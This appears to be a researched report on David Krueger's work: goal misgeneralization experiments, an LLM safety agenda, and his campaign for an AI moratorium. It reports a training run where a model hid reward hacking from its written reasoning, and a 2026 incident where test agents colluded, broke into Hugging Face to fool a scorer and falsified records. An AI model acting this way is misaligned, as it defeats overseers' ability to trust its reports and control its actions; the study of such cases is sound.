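Krueger joined this project after its first preprint. Its original authors had met through the AI Safety Camp, a programme that forms teams for safety research. Lauro Langosco and Jack Koch independently proposed demonstrating the problem, and Lee Sharkey came up with the coin experiment described below. Krueger proposed the formal definition and one of the maze experiments, and contributed heavily to the writing. Hubinger and colleagues had described the problem in 2019, but nobody had shown it happening in a trained agent.

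The formal definition compares two explanations of a policy's behaviour. One treats the policy as an agent with some goal, and the other treats it as a device, a fixed rule with no goal behind it:

agent score = sum over goals of (prior plausibility of the goal × probability of the behaviour given that goal)

device score = sum over rules of (prior plausibility of the rule × probability of the behaviour given that rule)

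A policy shows goal misgeneralization if it earns low reward in the new setting but its agent score is, on average, higher than its device score, meaning that a goal explains its behavior better than a mindless rule would.

The researchers checked this in a small grid where any accessible square could be the goal. For a policy that reliably went to the goal's old location, the calculation gave a probability of over 99.9% that it was an agent. For one that had memorized a route and got stuck when it started somewhere else, the probability was under 7%. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, and that the plausibility of each goal is hard to judge in advance. In their video-game experiments, they instead infer the goal from what the agent does.

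### Coins, cheese and keys

Those experiments use modified games from Procgen, a benchmark that generates new levels automatically so that agents can't succeed by memorizing a few. In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end. When the researchers moved it, the agent still ran skilfully to the end of the level, generally passing the coin on the way.

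The agent missed the coin somewhat less often than it would have if the coin were invisible, so it did not ignore the coin entirely. The problem shrank greatly when just 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, and more such levels helped further. Placing the coin randomly in a small share of levels can therefore help more than adding thousands of levels with the coin in its usual place.

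A mouse trained to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze also went to the corner when the cheese was elsewhere. In the experiment Krueger proposed, the cheese appeared at random within a region around the corner, and the researchers enlarged the region step by step. The mouse kept relying on location until the region was quite large, even though the corner was by then an imperfect guide to the cheese.

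Another mouse learned to reach a yellow diagonal line. When given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it went to the gem 89% of the time (n = 102, excluding cases where the red line blocked the way). This is a less convincing example of a *wrong* goal, because the training reward fits both "go to yellow things" and "go to lines". It does show that when the reward fits more than one goal, the network's tendencies determine which one it learns.

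Keys and Chests is closer to what one might worry about in practice. The agent earns reward only for opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key made sense. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still collected all the keys before opening the last chests, which only delayed its reward. Sometimes it even tried to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory display. It had learned to pursue keys for their own sake, perhaps because they gave it something to aim for more often than chests did.

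The oddest result was that two parts of the CoinRun agent seemed to have learned different goals. The critic estimates how much reward lies ahead, and the actor chooses the moves and learns from the critic's estimates. The critic gave high values to the end of the level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. The researchers then made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, so an actor that shared its goal would have stayed there. Instead, the actor went through the wall all 114 times it reached it.

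The actor had learned to move right from a critic that had learned something like "get to the wall", and neither had learned to get the coin. This makes it harder to check a system's goals by reading its value estimates, because even a critic with the right goal might have trained an actor with a different one.

"Goal" has a modest meaning here. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that other goals could explain some of the behaviour, and they do not claim to have found a learned inner optimizer, a search process inside the network with its own objective. Much of the earlier discussion was about such optimizers. A network that had only learned to keep moving right and jump over obstacles would behave in much the same way in CoinRun.

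### Training on the levels that expose a proxy

If a few well-chosen levels can fix the problem, a training method could search for them. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) study this idea in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, which Krueger co-wrote after returning to Mila.

Suppose the mouse earns one point for reaching the cheese, and the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of training mazes. A mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most 0.01 points on average. Real training never finds the perfect policy, so suppose it accepts any policy whose average score is within 0.02 points of the best. That includes always running to the corner, which may earn nothing after deployment if the cheese is never there. The first theorem shows more generally that if the share of training levels that expose the proxy goal is no larger than the training's tolerance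 for error, at least one acceptable policy will pursue the proxy goal in deployment. The theorem doesn't give the probability that training will find such a policy.

The alternative is to minimize regret:

regret in a level = best achievable return in that level − the agent's return

An adversary picks the mazes where the agent's regret is greatest, and the agent trains to reduce it. The adversary would give the corner-running mouse only mazes with the cheese elsewhere, and the regret could approach a full point. A perfect policy would have zero regret everywhere, because the agent can see which maze it is in. So a policy within 0.02 of the minimax optimum has an average regret of at most 0.02 on any mix of the available mazes, including the mix it meets in deployment. This second theorem rules out serious goal misgeneralization within those mazes.

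Subtracting the best achievable return also avoids a problem Risk Extrapolation had with the foggy farm, where even a good classifier makes more mistakes. A maze with no reachable cheese produces no regret, so the adversary isn't rewarded for choosing it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that training on the worst raw return doesn't avoid this problem and can still lead to goal misgeneralization.

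They tested the idea in three grid environments: one with cheese usually in a corner, one with cheese usually on a dish, and a version of Keys and Chests. Ordinary training on randomly drawn levels worked only when about 10% of levels exposed the proxy in the corner and key environments, and about 1% in the dish environment, so the 2% that was enough in CoinRun does not apply generally. With the cheese in the corner, every regret-based method they tried worked when 1% of levels exposed the proxy. The best combination used an adversary that edits levels as well as selecting them and is given the true best return. It worked in all three environments even when only one level in 100,000 exposed the proxy.

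But knowing the true best return requires solving each level exactly, which is possible for a small maze but not for most tasks of practical interest. In practice, the highest return the agent has ever achieved on that level is used instead. In Keys and Chests, this worked so badly that the editing adversary did worse than ordinary training. Chests are scarce in the revealing levels, so the agent rarely happens to get a high return there, and its regret is underestimated.

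The guarantee also assumes that developers can generate training levels that expose the proxy goal, even if they don't know what that goal is, and that the reward in those levels is correct. If no simulated farm has its barn in the south, for example, the adversary can't find a level that exposes the proxy goal.

### An agenda for language models

Inability and wrong aims are also easy to confuse in language models. A chatbot that gives a bad answer may not know the right one, or it may not be trying to give it, and standard benchmarks can't distinguish the two cases. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) includes this among many problems. Krueger is the last of the agenda's 42 authors and one of several in an advisory role.

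It sets out 18 challenges and more than 200 research questions, each meant to be roughly the size of a graduate thesis. The challenges fall into three groups:

- Scientific understanding (seven challenges), such as how models learn from examples in a prompt and why capabilities change with scale.
- Development and deployment methods (six), such as the limits of fine-tuning, flawed evaluations, and attacks that get round a model's safeguards.
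- Sociotechnical challenges (five), such as whose values a model should follow, misuse, effects on work and inequality, and governance.

Anwar and colleagues call a system *aligned* if it is trying to behave as its developer intends, whether or not it succeeds. They call it *safe* to the extent that it is unlikely to contribute to unplanned, undesirable harms, which depends on how people use it as well as on the model. *Assurance* is their term for any way of providing evidence that a system is safe or aligned, such as testing it, explaining its internal processing, or showing that its developer followed responsible practices.

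A model can be aligned without being safe. Alignment makes a model more dangerous if its developer wants to do harm, and a model can follow its developer's wishes while going against everyone else's. The agenda's definition of safety is a little awkward because it leaves out intentional harm, even though one of the agenda's challenges is devoted to misuse. The agenda's most useful feature is its emphasis on assurance, which fits Krueger's earlier emphasis on trust.

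An agenda can pick problems that turn out to matter, even though it can't be right or wrong in the way an experiment can. Events in 2026 bear on two of this agenda's challenges, misleading written reasoning and the safety of groups of agents. The comparison between the agenda and these events is this report's own.

### Reasoning that leaves out the shortcut

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can read it to try to understand why a model did what it did. Anwar and colleagues warned that such reasoning "may be misleading", and listed it among the obstacles to explaining model behaviour.

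Google later measured one way this can happen, in a small training run that put direct pressure on what a model wrote in its reasoning. The run was not part of any production model. Its results appear in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). Over the course of training, words associated with reward hacking (getting a high score by an unintended shortcut) became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of reward hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

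If the 26% rise reflects the number of shortcuts, those the model didn't mention roughly quadrupled. Anyone who judged the run by its written reasoning would have thought the model was improving.

Google also hid the reasoning from the training process in a comparable run, and the model kept mentioning its shortcuts at about the same rate. Direct pressure on the reasoning is therefore the likely cause. But the evidence is one small run that Google analysed after the fact, and we can infer little from it about how faithful a model's reasoning is when training puts no direct pressure on it.

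This was reward hacking, as in the boat race, and the pressure on the reasoning made it harder to spot. It wasn't goal misgeneralization in Langosco and colleagues' sense, where a model scores badly because it pursues the wrong goal.

### Many agents together

Another of the agenda's challenges is that testing agents one at a time doesn't assure their safety as a group. Anwar and colleagues wrote that agents built on the same model may fail in the same way at the same time, that groups may be able to do things no member can do alone, and that agents may collude. Research on groups of simpler reinforcement learning agents may not carry over to language models.

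In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two staff from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining the incident.

OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them communicated through an improvised message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 later joined the attack. Many had received unintentionally impossible tasks and were looking for a way to fool the automated scorer. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked.

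The group reached milestones that no agent could have reached alone, often because some agents risked failing their own task to run experiments that would inform the rest. The agents also divided the work. One agent sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active, and others passed parts of their work further down. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had at some point received work that traced back to that first agent.

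That is strong evidence for two of the agenda's concerns, collusion and abilities that appear only in a group. The evidence for correlated failure is less clear. Hundreds of agents went wrong together, but they ran on more than one model and many faced the same kind of impossible task, so their shared situation may explain the failures as much as a shared model does.

The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, far too many to read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. Their data lacked a small fraction of the relevant activity. Some of the agents under investigation had also tried to tamper with their own records, and about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated contained small falsifications. However, these agents often wrote openly in their reasoning about what they were doing, including when they recognized that the attack was outside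 their assigned task. This reasoning was one of the investigators' main sources, although such reasoning can be misleading.

Many of the agents in the OpenAI incident were already trying to cheat on their own when they came across the others, so the incident doesn't show that agents that are safe alone become unsafe together. It is closer to a case of misbehaving agents becoming much more effective once they could work together. Testing the agenda's claim in its strictest form would require agents that behave well alone but badly in a group.

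## What has Krueger done and argued since returning to Montréal?

Krueger moved back to Montréal in late 2024 as an assistant professor in "Robust, Reasoning and Responsible AI" at the Université de Montréal and a core member of Mila. Krueger also holds a professorship from IVADO, a consortium of five Quebec universities, and HEC Montréal describes an IVADO initiative with the same three adjectives as the job title. In 2025 CIFAR named Krueger a Canada CIFAR AI Chair, which gives professors stable research funding, according to Mila's *Professor David Scott Krueger Appointed Canada CIFAR AI Chair*. Krueger is on leave from the faculty job for 2026, the year of most of the campaigning described below.

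### What models retain about their training

*Fresh in memory* (Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger, 2025) tests whether language models carry any record of when they learned something. Such a record could undermine attempts to overwrite a dangerous fact by training a model on documents that state something else, because the model might distinguish the newer information from the old. Krueger's two co-authors were at Cambridge, so the paper continues the work of the earlier group there.

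They took Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model, and trained it further on six sets of questions and answers about famous people, one set after another. Every person appeared under a meaningless alias such as "sjdhf", so the model could not draw on what it already knew. The researchers then asked a new kind of question about each alias and recorded the model's activations, the numbers inside the network as it processes text. They averaged the activations for each set and measured where each average fell along one direction:

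position of a set = average activation for that set, projected onto the direction between the first and last sets' averages

The six positions matched the exact order of training. A line drawn between the first and last sets necessarily separates those two, but the other four didn't have to fall in order. A line drawn using only the fifth and sixth sets also ordered all six correctly.

A probe, meaning a simple classifier that reads the activations, distinguished aliases in the first set from those in the last with over 90% accuracy (chance is 50%), even on aliases it had not been trained on. When the researchers trained the model on an earlier set again, that set moved to the "most recent" end, which suggests that the direction tracks when the model was last trained on the material. But after they then trained the model for 30 passes on all six sets shuffled together, so that every set was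 equally recent, the probe still reached about 63%, a result Krasheninnikov and colleagues leave unexplained.

They also don't show that models use this information unprompted. After extra training, the model was about 80% accurate at naming the stage at which it had seen an unfamiliar alias, so the information is at least usable. The largest model they tried had 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

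Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder, is paying for a project of Krueger's on "semantic test set contamination", which happens when a model's training data contains the test questions in different words. It would be like testing the cow classifier on new photographs of the cows it was trained on. Other researchers published on the phenomenon in 2023, so Schmidt Sciences exaggerates in calling it "novel and unstudied".

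In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026), a study Krueger did not work on, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues measured how common this contamination is. They searched the public training data of the Olmo 3 model and found reworded versions of every problem in one programming benchmark and of about 76% in another. No single standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates. In a separate experiment, they mixed reworded questions from a reasoning benchmark into training data at a realistic rate, about 4 items in 10,000. Scores on the benchmark's other questions rose by 10 to 11 points. In their main experiments, such gains mostly did not carry over to related benchmarks. These results fit the thesis's criticism of benchmarks and go slightly further, because they cast doubt even on benchmark scores as evidence of capability.

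### From one sentence to a campaign

Krueger's best-known public act, initiating the Statement on AI Risk in 2023, came before the return to Montréal. The statement, a single sentence published by the Center for AI Safety, is that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio and hundreds of other researchers signed it. Late in 2023 Krueger was a research director at the UK government's Frontier AI Taskforce, which became the AI Security Institute.

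The statement called for governments to take a risk seriously but didn't specify what they should do about it. That probably helps explain why so many people could sign it, including people building the technology. Evitable, the nonprofit Krueger announced in November 2025, has a much narrower demand. It wants to end the race to develop superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at everything.

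Evitable works on public opinion. Its fundraising page describes a plan for 2026 that starts with explainers, videos and media appearances, moves on to partnerships with civil society groups, and ends with an effort to make the US midterm elections a "referendum" on frontier AI, the most capable systems. Evitable planned to test its messages with polls and focus groups. At the time, Krueger was funding Evitable, and donors had tentatively promised about $40,000. Evitable acknowledges that the work could backfire by polarizing the issue along party lines or damaging the reputation of AI safety researchers. It aims to avoid this by checking facts, avoiding hyperbole and seeking political balance.

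One donor, commenting on the page, credits Evitable with opinion pieces in *USA Today* and the *Guardian*. Krueger has also blogged daily for a month and appeared publicly with Senator Bernie Sanders in Washington, according to Krueger's forum posts. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar later introduced a bill to ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development.

After the midterms, Krueger (2026), in *The midterms weren’t really about data centers*, argued that voters had decided roughly as Evitable hoped. Of 41 ballot measures related to data centres, 40 went against the industry. Krueger also cites polls in which most Americans favour a pause on AI development. The polls are better evidence of views on AI than the ballots, because a person can vote against a data centre over electricity bills alone. An AP-NORC survey also found that 64% of Americans think AI is developing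 too fast, which josefely (2026), in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, cites as support for a slowdown. However, people who think AI is developing too fast don't necessarily want to stop it indefinitely. There is also no evidence of how much Evitable contributed to the votes or to public opinion.

### Losing influence without a takeover

Evitable wants to stop AI, not just make it safer, partly because of gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence over society as AI replaces people in its institutions. Krueger set out the idea with Jan Kulveit and others in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025).

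The argument begins with why institutions serve people. Laws and elections are part of the reason, but institutions also need people. Companies need workers, and customers with wages to spend. States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Culture has had to spread through human minds, so ideas that ruin the people who hold them have tended not to last. Because people can withhold what institutions need, they have leverage even where their formal rights are weak.

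AI could remove governments' need for people's work. A government might get half its revenue from taxes on wages. If companies replace workers with AI because it is cheaper, the government comes to depend on taxing a few AI companies instead. It then has less to gain from schools and clinics that keep people productive, and more to gain from pleasing those companies. If software also replaces officials and soldiers, the government no longer has to worry that they will refuse an order.

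The losses then reinforce one another. People normally use influence in one area to repair damage in another, as when voters tax companies that have grown too powerful. But people who have lost their wages have less money to spend on politics, and AI-generated media increasingly shapes their political demands. Politicians who depend less on them do less to protect their incomes. Companies and countries that hold back risk losing to rivals, so they may all go along with a change that none of them would have chosen.

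This could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked. Krueger summarized the argument for the Canadian parliamentary committee, saying that even if companies keep control of superintelligent AI at first, they will replace people throughout society, and political power will pass to systems that decide too quickly for people to take part.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that people in this story hardly react. Each loss only causes more losses, but real societies also produce negative feedback, because people interpret what is happening to them, organize, and fight back. Jedlička attributes this omission to a kind of technological determinism, in which technology changes and society adjusts. The history of weapons suggests otherwise, since people decide whether to build a technology and then whether to adopt it. Jedlička argues that the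 expectation of powerful AI could cause severe social conflict before the AI arrives, and that this conflict could slow, redirect or reverse the process.

This is a good objection to how smoothly the story goes, and Krueger's account of the midterms supports it. In it, voters pushed back while they still had jobs and votes that mattered. Evitable only makes sense if voters can push back.

But the objection is weaker against the mechanism. Strikes work because employers need workers, and mass protests often succeed when soldiers refuse to shoot. If AI weakens those forms of resistance, a backlash might stop the process early on but would have much less power once most people have become economically unnecessary. Jedlička shows that slow, unopposed decline is unlikely, but not that the opposition would win.

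### Stopping or slowing

On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay calling on the industry to slow down. The essay included a three-step plan, Chen (2026) reported in *Anthropic's CEO proposes a three-step plan to curb AI development*. By that night, the heads of OpenAI, SpaceX's AI division and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed, while Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia had dissented, according to Parekh (2026) in *‘All Together Now’ in AI*.

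Two days later Krueger told Vennavally-Rao that such calls were "very, very welcome" but did not go far enough. He wanted an "immediate, indefinite international moratorium on frontier AI development".

Krueger gave the parliamentary committee reasons for each of those adjectives. The moratorium should be immediate because, without action, superintelligence may be about five years away, and an international agreement takes time. It should be indefinite because nobody knows how to control such a system or how to show that one is safe. Existing tests can reveal that a system is dangerous, but passing them doesn't prove it safe. It has to be international because the usual argument against stopping is that China will carry on.

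In *AI is not inevitable*, Krueger argues that disaster is not certain, but the risk is large and not worth taking if any tolerable alternative exists. The break-ins by AI agents in the summer of 2026 made the worry more concrete. In Democracy Now!'s *Amid Growing Fears of Rogue AI* (2026), Krueger said such incidents should be expected given how little developers understand their models, and added, "We just don't know how to build it safely. End of story."

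The incidents support the claim that current systems are poorly controlled. Krueger's further claim, that no amount of investment should be expected to solve the problem in the foreseeable future, is harder to support. The evidence offered to the committee was that a decade of research and thousands of papers had not produced a solution. That is a reason for pessimism, but many research problems have been solved after long periods without progress towards a solution being apparent.

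Amodei disagrees with Krueger on this point. Krueger told the committee that the companies' plan is "basically to roll the dice". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the comparison to dice with a fixed chance of disaster, arguing that the risk depends on how developers train, inspect and restrain their models. If he is right, a slower pace would improve safety by giving developers time to do this work, whereas it would mostly just delay the risk if Krueger is right about the methods.

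Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks and, as an experiment, will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares this slowdown to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 km/h to 85. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should regulate itself, given that Anthropic is winning the race it proposes to slow.

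Some people who work on pacing also think it is insufficient. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that AI companies disclose how they use their computing power, let independent auditors check those disclosures, and shift most of that power from capabilities research to serving customers and safety work. They estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. They think this would most likely not prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the year to set up something more durable. Their assessment is probably the best support for Krueger's complaint, because they are trying to make pacing work.

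Bengio, Krueger's former master's supervisor, puts more hope in research. His nonprofit LawZero is working on AI that would estimate what is true without pursuing goals. Such a system could also block another AI's action if it estimated that harm was too likely. In a recent letter, Bengio asked workers at frontier AI companies to consider leaving, and Scott (2026), in *We need all hands on deck to head off AI risks*, connects the letter with efforts to gain time for safe-by-design AI. A moratorium would provide a lot of time, so Krueger's and Bengio's programmes are compatible. But Bengio's has a technical goal that could one day justify resuming AI development, and Krueger is much less hopeful of reaching such a goal soon.

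### Hidden chips, rivals and delayed cures

Krueger's practical case depends on chips. *AI is not inevitable* proposed getting rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that make them. By November 2026, Krueger had worked with a team of 26 researchers to propose a less drastic "hardwired" pause, in which manufacturers stop making chips that can train AI and make "inference-only" chips instead. These would only run approved models, so a thief or smuggler could not use them to build a more powerful model.

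The obvious worry is that a government could develop AI secretly by hiding existing chips or making new ones. Krueger replies that authorities could locate and govern more than 99.9% of existing chips, and that secret manufacture would be extremely difficult. In *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday (2026) likewise cite severe bottlenecks in the chip supply chain to explain how a pause could work.

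If the world had 20 million AI chips, the 0.1% missing from the 99.9% figure would be 20,000 chips, enough for a serious training run if one government held them all. Those chips would become more useful as researchers found more efficient training methods. The plan in *The Closing Window* (2026) therefore restricts both hardware and some research, including work on distributed training, which spreads a training run across separate sites. It would gather all but small clusters of chips into monitored data centres.

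Running approved models could also cause problems if they became good enough to do AI research themselves. *The Closing Window* proposes adding checks on what people use the most dangerous models for, and extending the monitoring even to small clusters that could run them. Evitable argues that a pause is feasible without mass surveillance. That may be true of a pause that starts now, but it becomes less plausible the longer governments wait.

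Even if a pause could be perfectly enforced, governments would have to want one. Kahan (2026) reported in the Hebrew article *Silicon Valley Wants to Curb AI* that President Trump refuses to give up the American lead over China, and that Beijing has accused the Americans of hypocritical Cold War tactics. josefely, writing for people sympathetic to a slowdown, argues that it doesn't work for one country to slow down alone.

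Krueger answers that the hardwired pause doesn't require trusting China, because the chips limit what anyone can do. This deals with cheating, but somebody still has to persuade both governments to replace the chips they have. Krueger addresses that problem by comparing superintelligence to nuclear weapons. Countries have slowed the spread of nuclear weapons without stopping it, and Krueger argues that preventing superintelligence might be easier because no country has it yet. The comparison is weaker than it looks, since AI chips are already in use all over the world and make a great deal of money. Krueger accepts that the barriers are political.

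Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, offer a partial answer that doesn't require China's consent. Chinese companies learn from American models by training on their outputs, and may steal algorithms and models. Slower American progress would leave them less to copy. The United States would therefore give up less by slowing down first, though Chinese developers could still make progress of their own.

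The remaining objection is that an indefinite halt would deprive people of what AI could offer them. Amodei, who began as a biologist hoping to find treatments for diseases that had affected family members, expects AI to bring enormous benefits in medicine and science and in reducing poverty. On this view, a halt would also harm people, because some would die of diseases that a more capable system would have helped to cure.

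Krueger told the committee that even getting rid of the chips would be worth it, given the risk. The newer proposal would require giving up much less, because people could keep using approved models, which already help with research. They would still miss out on discoveries that only more capable models could make while the moratorium lasted. People will probably accept that loss if they think the chance of extinction is 20%, but not if they think careful developers can reduce it to one in a million.
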